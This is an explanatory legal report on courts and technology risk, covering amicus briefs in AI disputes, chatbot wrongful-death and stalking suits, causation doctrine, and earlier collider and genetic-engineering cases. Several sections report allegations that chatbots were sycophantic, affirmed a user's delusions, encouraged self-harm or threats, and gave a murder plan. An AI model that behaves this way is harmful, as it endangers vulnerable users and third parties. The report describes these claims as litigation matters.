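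Twelve former OpenAI employees had less success. They had worked there at various times between 2018 and 2024, many on safety or policy. In April 2025, the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig asked Gonzalez Rogers to accept their brief. According to NBC San Diego, they wrote that taking control away from the nonprofit "would fundamentally violate its mission". They also described meetings and memos in which OpenAI's leaders had promised to put that mission first. One of them called Altman a "person of low integrity" (Goldman 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*).

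The judge turned the employees down because their brief "contains factual assertions" and did not help her with the legal issues. She had refused the injunction by then and was deciding which of Musk's claims the law allowed. A commenter on the same post called the brief an attempted "end-run around the rules of evidence" and pointed out that Musk could have asked the employees for evidence directly.

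This seems right, although it is a little odd that the judge accepted a brief from outsiders and refused one from former employees. The employees' firsthand knowledge concerned adjudicative facts, which belong in testimony. One of the twelve, Rosie Campbell, did testify at the trial, and she conceded that OpenAI probably handled safety better than Musk's own company, which an amicus brief supporting Musk would have been very unlikely to mention.

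### Anthropic's rivals and the Pentagon

In March 2026, Anthropic sued the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War. The company had refused to let the military use its Claude models for fully autonomous lethal weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon had responded by labeling it a supply-chain risk.

Within hours, employees of OpenAI and Google asked to file a brief supporting Anthropic, their competitor. The 37 signers, acting in a personal capacity, included Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*). They wrote that current AI "cannot safely or reliably handle fully autonomous lethal targeting" (Newswav, *OpenAI and Google workers back Anthropic in legal battle with US government*). In June, Google and OpenAI employees again warned the court about lethal weapons without human oversight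 (Briseño, 2026, *OpenAI, Google Workers Back Anthropic In DOD Usage Feud*).

This is a meaningful sign of expert concern because researchers don't often take a rival's side in court. But not all the signers were disinterested, since Anthropic's corporate disclosure lists Google as an affiliate, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. A witness would also need much more support for the claim about targeting. A government lawyer could have asked Dean which weapons he had tested, how often they chose the wrong target and whether soldiers do any better.

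Microsoft (2026), which builds Anthropic's models into products it sells to the military, wrote mostly about the cost of removing them. It briefly added that AI should not conduct domestic mass surveillance or put the country in a position where machines "could independently start a war". Former military leaders predicted that the government's measures would harm readiness and operational safety. Former national security officials, Catholic theologians and trade associations also filed briefs, according to Law360.

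Four human rights and technology groups filed a brief supporting neither side. They argued that Anthropic's objection to fully autonomous weapons overlooked the danger that semi-autonomous AI already posed to civilians, according to the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Human Rights & Tech Justice Organizations Urge Court* (2026). Neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon had much reason to raise that point, so the brief probably added more than another brief supporting Anthropic would have.

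Judge Lin granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction on March 26. She wrote in her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) that the case was not about who should decide which military uses of AI are safe. She took her account of Claude's limits from sworn statements by Anthropic's executives. Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders, had said that if the government used Claude for mass surveillance, Claude might collect far more information than intended and so accidentally break privacy laws. He also said that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably.

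Lin used the amicus briefs mainly to show that the government's measures were discouraging debate and harming the public. She quoted the AI employees' phrase "catastrophic misuse", but only to describe what experts might become afraid to discuss. One amicus had called the measures "attempted corporate murder". Lin replied that they "might not be murder" but would cripple Anthropic.

She also wrote that the amici had "credibly described" harms to the public, though nobody had cross-examined them. The government's deadline to respond came only four days after the deadline for briefs supporting Anthropic. Larsen criticizes this kind of weak check, but it probably did little damage here, because the government did not dispute that its measures would discourage an ordinary person from speaking out.

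The briefs did not decide the dispute. Lin ruled for Anthropic again in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), but the D.C. Circuit upheld a parallel designation in September. Outside groups supported Anthropic there too, including the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group (ACLU and Center for Democracy and Technology's *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026)).

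### Oil-eating bacteria and a particle collider

In Diamond v. Chakrabarty (1980), the Supreme Court decided whether Ananda Chakrabarty could patent a bacterium he had engineered to break down crude oil. The People's Business Commission, an activist group, filed an amicus brief against patents on living things. According to the Court's opinion, briefs in the case warned of pollution, disease and lost genetic diversity, and quoted scientists, including Nobel laureates, who feared that genetic research might threaten the human race.

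Chief Justice Warren Burger called these warnings a "gruesome parade of horribles". He wrote that the Court was "without competence to entertain these arguments", either to dismiss them as fantasies or to act on them, and that opponents should take them to Congress. He also doubted that refusing patents would stop the research. By five votes to four, the Court held that the patent statute covered Chakrabarty's bacterium. The warnings failed because the Court was deciding what the statute meant, and the danger of genetic engineering had little bearing on that.

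Nobel laureates were more useful in the appeal over the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that the plaintiffs said could destroy the Earth. A group of physicists, two of them laureates, had made a submission to the trial court. On appeal, the plaintiffs' interpretation of it suggested that the physicists agreed with them, so the physicists filed an amicus brief to correct this. The appeals court dismissed the appeal for lack of standing.

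Atlantic Legal Foundation's *But the World Might Explode*, written by the lawyers who filed the physicists' brief, describes that brief. The brief argued that the United States paid only 10 percent of the project's cost, so withdrawing the money would not stop the collider. The physicists had no special expertise in standing, but they were the best authority on what they had meant in their earlier submission. The judges could check whether the plaintiffs had misread that submission by comparing it with the plaintiffs' account, without having to understand particle physics.

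### What a brief could do in the suit to stop AI development

Amicus briefs could help the four nonprofits suing the AI companies in San Francisco. In them, AI researchers could explain technical terms to the judge, show that the plaintiffs are not alone in fearing catastrophe, and describe what might happen if the court does nothing.

To prove that a particular company's next model would create a serious risk, the nonprofits would need admissible evidence. A brief is not evidence, no matter how many eminent people sign it, and the nonprofits couldn't count on an appeal to fill the gap, because appeals courts generally don't consider new evidence. A researcher who has seen alarming test results inside an AI company would help the nonprofits more by giving them a sworn statement than by signing a brief, although the company's lawyers could then question the researcher about it.

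## How do courts decide whether an AI system caused an injury?

Standing is rarely a problem when an AI system has already hurt someone. A bereaved parent, for example, plainly has an injury, but still has to prove that the company did something wrong and that this led to the death. Causation is usually harder to prove than wrongdoing. None of the chatbot suits described below has reached a jury, but juries have decided cases about a driver-assistance system and about social media apps.

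### What the plaintiff has to prove

Most injury suits include a claim of negligence. The plaintiff must show that the defendant owed the injured person a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused a real injury. The judge decides whether there was a duty, and the jury normally decides the rest. A company usually has to guard only against the kinds of harm that a sensible person would foresee, but it can be liable even if the exact accident was unforeseeable.

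In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula. A defendant is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss.

Suppose a chatbot company could spend $3 million a year on a filter that ends conversations about self-harm. The filter would prevent two serious injuries a year, each valued at $5 million. (These numbers are invented.) Before counting any harm to other users, the filter's net benefit is $7 million a year. But it might also cut off 200,000 harmless conversations a year, including those of students writing about *Hamlet*. If each interruption costs the user more than $35 worth of trouble, the total exceeds $7 million, and the company can reasonably do without the filter. Jurors don't have to do this arithmetic, but lawyers argue about the same quantities.

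Product liability focuses on the product more than the maker's behavior, so under strict liability a company can owe damages for a defective product even if it was careful. California's Supreme Court set out two tests for a defective design in Barker v. Lull Engineering (1978). A product fails the first if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and the second if its risks outweigh its benefits. The second test takes into account how likely and serious the injury was, whether a safer design was feasible, how much that design would have cost, and how much less useful it would have made the product.

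In California, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Many other states make the plaintiff prove that a reasonable safer design existed. The California rule helps people suing AI companies, since the companies have most of the test results.

A product can also be defective because it lacks an adequate warning. The plaintiff then has to show that a proper warning would have changed what happened.

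These rules apply to products, but OpenAI's court filings describe ChatGPT as a service, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) explains that some judges avoid the general question of whether an AI system is a product and ask whether a particular feature works like a safeguard or another ordinary product component.

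### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer, downloaded Character.AI in April 2023 and talked mostly to chatbots imitating characters from *Game of Thrones*. He became withdrawn and his schoolwork suffered. A therapist who didn't know about the app diagnosed him with anxiety and a mood disorder, and blamed social media. Sewell died in February 2024, moments after his last exchange with one of the chatbots.

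In 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of Garcia's suit go ahead after the companies asked her to dismiss it. Courts don't generally treat ideas and words as products, so Conway allowed product claims over the app's design but not over ideas or expressions in the chatbots' conversations. The design claims covered the app's failure to confirm users' ages, its lack of a way to report problems, and the human mannerisms that the company gave its characters, such as "Uhm" and an ellipsis that imitated typing.

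Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were "only possible because of the alleged design defects". That is a generous view of causation, because confirming Sewell's age would not by itself have kept him off the app, which was rated for ages 12 and up at the time.

Conway also found that the companies could owe Sewell a duty of care. She noted that Garcia cited no authority for her argument that the duty came from the company's control over an app aimed at minors, but Florida law imposes a duty on anyone who creates a foreseeable risk and can control it. Garcia alleged that Google had refused to release an earlier chatbot built by Character.AI's founders, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google employees had warned that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to a model's text, and they quoted an academic paper on the dangers of language models. If Garcia could prove this, it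 would help show what Google knew about the risk.

The companies mainly argued that the First Amendment protects chatbot output as speech that users have a right to receive. At that stage, Conway was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech, because the companies had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" should count. Even if a court ruled that the output is speech, such a suit might continue, since some speech has no constitutional protection, as the law professor Mary Anne Franks notes in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*.

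Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, so her ruling is not evidence that the app caused Sewell's death. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warned that intermediate wins like this one might give plaintiffs "false hope". The parties settled in January 2026, before the court could decide whether the app had caused his death. The court then dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalize their agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The companies settled similar suits in Colorado, New York and Texas at the same time without disclosing the terms, Dawn reported.

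### Could it cause this, and did it?

Lawyers divide causation into two questions. General causation is whether something can cause a kind of injury, and specific causation is whether it caused a particular person's injury. Lawyers for several families made a general causation claim in a memo to the California courts, writing that chatbots like ChatGPT "can cause psychosis in unsuspecting users". The memo appears with the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order re Petition for Coordination* (2026).

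A list of tragedies can't prove general causation. The same memo cites OpenAI's August 2025 figure of 67.7 million weekly ChatGPT users in the United States. About 14 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT had no effect and its users resembled the general population, about 9,500 of them would still die by suicide each year. To find out whether ChatGPT raises the risk, researchers would need to compare its users with similar people who don't use it.

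Suppose such a study found that heavy users had 1.5 times the usual risk. Of every 150 deaths among them, 100 would have happened anyway, so the chance that the chatbot caused any particular death would be one in three. If the relative risk is R, that chance is (R − 1)/R, which is more than 50 percent only when R is more than 2. The families in the Daubert case lost in the Ninth Circuit partly because their experts couldn't show that the morning sickness drug more than doubled the risk of birth defects.

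This formula gives an average, but a plaintiff may have better evidence about the person who was injured. People who sue over chatbots often have a complete, dated record of what the product wrote and how the user replied, which plaintiffs in drug and chemical cases don't have.

A chatbot doesn't have to be the only cause of an injury. Under California's standard jury instruction, the defendant's conduct must have been a "substantial factor" in the harm, meaning more than a remote or trivial one. Conduct normally doesn't qualify if the same harm would have happened without it. A user's history of depression therefore doesn't by itself defeat a family's claim, but the company can offer it to the jury as another explanation for the harm.

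### Raine and the other ChatGPT suits

OpenAI offered that explanation in Raine v. OpenAI. Adam Raine's parents sued for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they argue that OpenAI could have used a safer design, because it already had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm.

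In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI called the death a tragedy that "was not caused by ChatGPT". The company said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it (Claims Journal, 2025). OpenAI also blamed his "misuse" of ChatGPT and pointed out that its terms prohibit asking for advice about suicide (TechSpot).

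The referrals could help either side. They are evidence that a safeguard was working, but also that ChatGPT detected the danger more than 100 times and the conversations continued. The misuse argument seems weaker, because product makers generally have to allow for misuse they can foresee. OpenAI would struggle to argue that it didn't foresee suicidal users, because it had built a safeguard for them.

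On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a blog post about safeguards it hoped to improve. In a California strict liability case, a plaintiff can use later safety improvements as evidence that the original design was defective. The federal rule generally allows such evidence only for other purposes, such as proving that a change was feasible when the company disputes it.

The case is still at an early stage. On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy combined it with 11 others for joint handling in San Francisco, which OpenAI supported and the Raines opposed. In July, lawyers said the number of suits could grow from about two dozen to 50 or more, and the litigation may take years (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex, 2026, *San Francisco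 judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*).

The families' lawyers blame ChatGPT's memory of intimate details across conversations, its imitation of human empathy, its constant availability, and its tendency to prolong conversations. They also allege that it is sycophantic, agreeing with users and affirming their emotions even when it should challenge them. Because these claims concern design, they fit into product liability more easily than a complaint about a single harmful reply.

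Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the plaintiffs, filed three more suits in October and expects them to join the San Francisco proceeding. One is over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who, according to his lawyers, had no history of mental health problems. If they are right, OpenAI can't rely on the explanation it gives in Raine, but having no known history of problems doesn't prove that the chatbot was responsible.

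### When a user attacks someone else

If a ChatGPT user hurts another person, OpenAI can also blame the attacker. A deliberate crime can break the chain of causation unless the crime was foreseeable.

One plaintiff is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known about the shooter's plans and had no obligation to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

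People generally have no duty to protect strangers from somebody else's crime. California's Supreme Court made an exception in 1976, when it held that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens. A chatbot company is not a therapist, and requiring it to report dangerous users would seriously harm users' privacy. The plaintiff has a better argument if the transcripts show that ChatGPT encouraged the attack, because she can then say that the product added to the danger rather than that OpenAI failed to stop a danger it had nothing to do with.

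Two other suits concern Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former tech worker who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The executor of Adams's estate sued in state court, and Soelberg's estate sued in federal court. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused OpenAI's request to put the federal case on hold. He doubted that the state case would resolve everything, because one suit is about whether ChatGPT contributed to the killing and the other about whether it contributed to the suicide, Daily Journal reported. The same conversations could have helped cause one death but not the other.

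Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a newer complaint, which alleges that ChatGPT gave a North Carolina woman a "personalized plan" to murder her husband and escape punishment. If the transcripts show this, the plaintiff won't need to argue about subtle effects of sycophancy. The jury would still have to decide whether the woman would have acted without the plan.

### The alleged stalker's account

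One plaintiff got an order against OpenAI four days after suing. She said that ChatGPT had fed her ex-boyfriend's delusions about her, produced false clinical reports that he sent to her family and colleagues, and encouraged him to send her death threats. Police had arrested him in January 2026, and prosecutors charged him with four felonies. He was found incompetent to stand trial and had recently left a mental health facility because of what she called a procedural failure by the state.

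On April 13, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until May 6, when the court would consider a longer injunction. Kahn also ordered the company to give the woman's lawyers the man's chat logs by April 17. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) notes that OpenAI had already suspended the account on April 8, the day before she sued, so the order placed little burden on the company.

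Unlike the nonprofits suing to stop AI development, the woman could name the person she feared, explain why he might act soon and identify the one account she wanted locked. Kahn could order three weeks of protection without finding that ChatGPT had caused the man's delusions or that chatbots are dangerous in general. The order still offered only partial protection, because a person with a locked account can try to open another or use a different company's chatbot.

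Her claim for damages will require more evidence. She alleges that OpenAI's automated system flagged the man's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" in August 2025 and shut it down. She says an employee restored it the next day, even though the logs contained the names of people he was targeting, and that OpenAI did nothing after she reported him. If she proves this, OpenAI will struggle to argue, as it does in the Florida shooting case, that it could not have known.

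### The social media trials

Social media companies have already tried many of the defenses that AI companies are now using. Thousands of plaintiffs, including families and school districts, say the companies designed their apps to be addictive to children. The companies relied on Section 230, a federal law that generally protects websites from liability for what other people post. In November 2025, a California judge refused to end the cases under Section 230 and sent three of them to trial as tests for the rest (Atkins 2025, *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss*). According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, Judge Carolyn Kuhl handled the California trials and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers has the parallel federal cases.

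The first plaintiff was a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M., who had started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial, leaving Meta and Google's YouTube as defendants. Kuhl applied California's test for experts and let Anna Lembke, a Stanford psychiatrist, testify to the jury on general causation, explaining how features of the apps can lead to addiction. Most research linking social media to poor mental health is correlational, so the companies could argue that unhappiness leads teenagers to spend more time online, rather than the reverse. On specific causation, Meta blamed K.G.M.'s difficult family life.

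In March 2026, the jury found that both companies were negligent and that their negligence was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M. It awarded $3 million in compensation, 70 percent of it from Meta, and another $3 million to punish the companies. Both disputed the verdict, and Google said it would appeal. The jurors only had to find that the apps contributed substantially to the harm, so they could reach this verdict even if they thought her family life also played a part.

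The verdict is encouraging for people suing over chatbots, though it doesn't bind any other jury. An AI company may also find it harder to use Section 230 as a defense, because its own model writes the replies. But K.G.M. could testify about what the apps had done to her, while in many of the chatbot cases the user is dead.

A state can avoid much of this problem by suing over deception. A day before the verdict for K.G.M., a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in penalties for violating the state's consumer protection law. The state did not have to prove why any particular child became ill. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, mainly alleging that it made unfounded claims that its products were safe (Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). If they prove that the claims were misleading, they may win penalties even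 if no expert can say what caused an individual death.

### Benavides v. Tesla

Benavides v. Tesla comes closest to a full trial of whether an AI product caused an injury. In 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and reached for it. The car went through an intersection where the road ended and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

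The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, had not monitored their attention well enough, and had encouraged them to trust it too much. Their experts included Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former adviser to the federal road safety agency, and Alan Moore, who reconstructs accidents. The plaintiffs' side recovered data from the car's computer that Tesla had said it could not find, so the experts could discuss what the system had detected before the crash. Tesla blamed McGee entirely. He had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control.

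In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. The jury valued the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. Tesla had said it would appeal.

The plaintiffs had several advantages that a family suing over a chatbot may lack. The injury was physical, and the car had recorded its speed and the driver's use of the pedals. General Motors already sold a safer system, which worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to check that drivers were watching the road. McGee was also alive to explain his actions, and he testified that he had trusted the technology too much.

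### What a safety researcher could prove

An expert in a chatbot case could get closest to this kind of evidence by replaying the conversation. Suppose a researcher gives the model the user's messages 200 times with its memory feature on and 200 times with it off, and the model encourages self-harm 60 times with memory on and 20 times with it off. Memory then accounts for about 40 of the 60 harmful replies, or two-thirds, so the feature was more likely than not responsible for any particular one. The company could run the same test to check the result.

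To test the model, a researcher would need the version the user had, with that user's settings and stored memories. Companies update and retire models often, so a plaintiff's lawyers should ask early for a court order to preserve that version. The many suits over GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, could share a single set of tests.

The test with memory off would also help show that a safer design was feasible. But to weigh the design's risks against its benefits, the jury would need to know how much worse the chatbot became for other users without memory. A researcher who measures how often a safeguard interrupts harmless conversations may be more useful than one who finds another way to make the model misbehave. If the company had run similar tests before release and seen similar failures, its records would be strong evidence that it knew of the danger.

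None of this would show that the reply caused the death. If jurors thought there was a 60 percent chance that it did, the chance that both links held would be 0.67 × 0.6, or about 40 percent. Each link can be likely while the whole chain is not, as with Justice Alito's five steps in the surveillance case. Judges don't normally tell jurors to multiply probabilities, so a plaintiff with these numbers might still win.

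An AI researcher can testify about what the model did and what would have made it behave differently, but has no special ability to say what a 16-year-old would have done if the model had replied differently. To explain why a particular person acted, the plaintiff would need other witnesses, such as a psychiatrist who has studied the medical records and friends who saw the person change. The full chat history may be the best evidence.

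## What did courts do when earlier technologies were said to threaten disaster?

An expert can test a claim about a chatbot's conversation by replaying it, which isn't possible with a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Judges faced this problem long before AI, in lawsuits over nuclear reactors, engineered bacteria and particle colliders. They rarely decided how dangerous the technology was. Opponents who won anything usually did so by showing that a government agency had skipped a step the law required.

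For each case, it helps to know what people feared, what evidence the court had, what legal ground it ruled on, and whether it evaluated the scientific claims.

### The collider that might swallow the Earth

In March 2008, Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometer ring under the border between France and Switzerland where physicists smash particles together at nearly the speed of light. CERN, a European physics laboratory, switched it on that September.

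In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), heard by the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, the plaintiffs described three ways the Large Hadron Collider might destroy the planet. It might turn the Earth into a lump of "strange" matter, create a microscopic black hole that would consume the Earth, or produce a magnetic monopole, a hypothetical particle that would set off a runaway reaction. The plaintiffs conceded that scientists had competing theories. The government replied with sworn statements and a safety review by a group of CERN's physicists, which found "no basis for any concerns" about new particles.

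Judge Helen Gillmor did not choose between them. The only law that could give her power over the case was the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires a federal agency to write an environmental impact statement before any "major Federal action" that would significantly affect the environment. An agency that isn't sure whether it needs one can write a shorter environmental assessment first. NEPA allows an agency to go ahead with a harmful project once it has honestly described the damage.

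So the judge considered how much the United States was involved in the collider. It had paid $531 million of the $5.84 billion construction cost, about 9 percent, and had helped build 38 of roughly 1,890 magnets. It could attend meetings of CERN's council but not vote. Earlier courts had found that a 10 percent share did not make a project a major federal action, so she dismissed the case. She wrote that Congress had not passed NEPA "for the purpose of allowing this debate to proceed in federal court".

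Wagner appealed and lost for a different reason. In the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit's *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), three judges held that he lacked standing because he had alleged at most that the experiments had "potential adverse consequences". They added that the United States did not control the collider and that Wagner had never properly served CERN, so an order in his favor would not have stopped the experiments. The ruling is three pages long and sets no precedent. An AI company could still use its reasoning about speculative fear, but not its reasoning about control, because a suit against OpenAI, for example, would name the organization that runs the system.

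Other collider suits ended similarly, with courts giving respectable reasons not to decide whether the machines were dangerous. Wagner had already sued over an older machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider on Long Island. Cartlidge (2010) reports in *Law and the end of the world* that a California court said it had no jurisdiction over a laboratory in New York, while a New York court dismissed a second suit because the California case was still pending. A Swiss court turned away a case against CERN because treaties give the laboratory immunity.

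### Judging the physicists instead of the physics

In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the law professor Eric Johnson argued that courts should have answered the question. If judges always find a reason not to decide, he wrote, nobody can challenge a scientific field's assessment of its own safety, but if they halt every experiment they can't understand, any crank can stop research. Johnson was not afraid of the collider and took no position on whether a judge should stop it.

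Courts can forbid something merely because it is too dangerous, though they seldom do. Johnson's best precedent is a 1946 case in which a railroad wanted to stop a coal company from pulling out the pillars that supported its mine, because a landslide might hit a train. The appeals court admitted that this was unlikely but sided with the railroad.

The usual ways of weighing evidence are less help here. Under Daubert, a judge asks whether a theory can be tested. The black hole theory could be confirmed only if the Earth were destroyed, and a year of safe operation would not prove that the next year would be safe. A judge also asks whether scientists in the field generally accept the theory, but in this case those scientists were the ones who wanted to run the experiment.

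Learned Hand's formula, which compares the cost of a precaution with the expected harm, can give whatever answer one wants, depending on the numbers chosen. Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, tried similar arithmetic on the Long Island collider. He assumed a 1 in 10 million chance of disaster each year for ten years and put the discounted cost of human extinction at $500 trillion, based on $50,000 a life. He found a net loss of $100 million. Johnson lowered the value of a life to $35,000, raised the yearly benefit of the research from $250 million to $350 million, and got a net gain of $1.1 billion. If each life is worth $5 million, a more standard figure, the expected loss from the same risk is $30 billion, not counting people not yet born.

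Johnson proposed that a judge who can't follow the experts' science should examine the experts themselves. His method has four parts, and he applied each to CERN.

A judge would start with the theory behind the safety claim, and trust it less if it is new or changing quickly. In 1999, physicists said that colliders were too weak to make black holes. By 2001, theorists had shown that the new collider might make them if space has extra dimensions. In 2003, CERN's reviewers said that any black holes would evaporate, and the next year a respected physicist questioned whether they would. The 2008 safety argument relied on eight white dwarf stars. Cosmic rays constantly hit these stars, which are dense enough to trap any black holes that result. If such black holes were dangerous, the stars should be gone.

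Safety arguments can also contain ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong calculation or a bad measurement. The safety argument cited a single 2007 paper for five of the eight stars. A team that reviewed the Long Island collider had calculated that, on one set of assumptions, the chance of disaster was below 1 in 5,000, and called this "a comfortable margin of error". The team revised its paper after the physicist Adrian Kent objected.

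The judge would then look for self-deception and pressure to conform, which lawyers could explore in depositions. At a talk at CERN, for example, the physicist John Ellis made a joke that would not encourage dissent. He asked people to raise their hands if they thought microscopic black holes would be stable, then reminded them that he was holding a laser.

Lastly, the judge would ask who employs the experts. Everyone who wrote the main papers on black holes at the new collider had a connection to CERN. Johnson thought it would be a scandal if a drug company vouched for its own product in this way.

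### Does Johnson's method work?

Cartlidge put the argument to the physicists. A CERN spokesman said that the safety report had gone through peer review and that outside scientists had endorsed it. Ellis thought a court would have to ask whether the science was right. The changing arguments did not worry him because, in his view, the same answer applied to each new speculation. Cosmic rays cause more violent collisions throughout the universe without destroying it. Don Lincoln, a physicist at the American laboratory Fermilab, did not want a project's fate to depend on "a silver tongue".

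Ellis also said that the safety reviews had no scientific motivation and were "a foregone conclusion". He meant that the physics was settled, but a plaintiff's lawyer could quote him to argue that the reviewers had decided the outcome in advance.

The deeper problem is mathematical. Johnson takes from the philosophers Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg the point that an expert's estimate holds only if the argument behind it is sound. In symbols, where X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound:

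P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

If the expert says that disaster is practically impossible, the first term is close to zero and nearly all the risk comes from the second. Johnson suggests a minimum of 6.3 in 100,000 for P(not A), the chance that the argument is unsound. That is the rate at which papers in a large medical database are retracted. The judge also needs P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the argument is unsound, because the machine may be safe even if the argument for its safety is flawed.

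If P(X|not A) is 1 in 1,000, the total risk is about 1 in 16 million, or roughly 380 expected deaths in the world of six billion people that Johnson used. If P(X|not A) is 1 in a billion, the expected number of deaths is 0.0004. Evidence about groupthink and employers can change a judge's estimate of P(not A), but it is almost no help in estimating P(X|not A), so the judge still needs physics to choose between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a billion.

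Most large projects would also do badly on Johnson's test, because people who build complicated machines tend to believe in them and to work for whoever owns them. A judge who treated a bad result as grounds for an injunction could stop almost anything new. The collider's years of running without incident since then don't refute Johnson, because a one-in-a-million gamble nearly always turns out fine.

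The method seems more useful for deciding how far to trust a safety report than whether to shut something down. Kent wanted independent experts to assess an experiment's risk against a limit agreed in advance, before anyone built the experiment. A judge who found that insiders had written the only safety report could reasonably want the same.

Johnson listed AI among the technologies that might come before a court next. AI companies would do worse than CERN on several of his questions, since the theory behind AI is new and the companies' own employees write most of their safety reports. But he assumed that people in a field are biased toward saying their work is safe, whereas many people who build AI say publicly that it might kill everyone. A judge would have to ask about their motives too.

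### Bacteria in a laboratory and in a potato field

In disputes over genetic engineering, judges had something easier to review, because a federal agency was in charge and had left a paper trail.

In *Mack v. Califano* (1978), a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, the plaintiff was a child who lived in Frederick, Maryland, near the Fort Detrick laboratories. Scientists there planned to put DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes cancer in mice, into bacteria. The plaintiff feared that even a tiny amount of the new organism would threaten people if it escaped, and offered sworn statements in support.

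The government answered that these witnesses had misunderstood the experiment. It said they were thinking of the ordinary *E. coli* that lives in the human gut, but the scientists would work in a high-containment laboratory with a feeble strain that depended on chemicals not found in nature. The American Society for Microbiology supported the experiment in an amicus brief.

By then the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the agency responsible, had completed an environmental impact statement. Under Supreme Court precedent, the judge had only to make sure that NIH had taken a "hard look" at the consequences, and he found that it had. He also remarked that none of the sworn statements showed that harm was likely, and he counted the loss of knowledge against the plaintiff. The experiment was a way to find out how such bacteria behaved, so an injunction would have stopped people from learning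 about the danger it was meant to prevent. AI companies could make the same argument against a suit to stop them from testing a model for dangerous abilities.

The next big case arose from a plan by University of California scientists to test a bacterium on a row of potatoes outdoors. They had altered the bacterium to protect plants from frost. NIH's 1976 guidelines had banned such releases, but in 1978 the agency gave its director the power to make exceptions. He approved this test without an impact statement or even the shorter assessment.

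The Foundation on Economic Trends, a group critical of biotechnology, sued with several others. In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1984), Judge John Sirica of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia wrote that his court was not "competent to address the host of scientific issues" and had no wish to speculate about them. He still stopped the experiment about a week before it was due to start. He could do so without deciding what the bacteria would do, because NIH had not written down what they might do.

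The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit agreed the following year in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985). Judge J. Skelly Wright quoted a congressional report that called releases of this kind a "low probability, high consequence risk", a description that would fit many fears about AI. The court held that NIH had not shown the "rigorous attention to environmental concerns" that the law required, and it kept the experiment on hold until the agency completed a proper assessment. It lifted Sirica's broader ban on approving other releases, but warned NIH that it could expect the same treatment if it was careless again.

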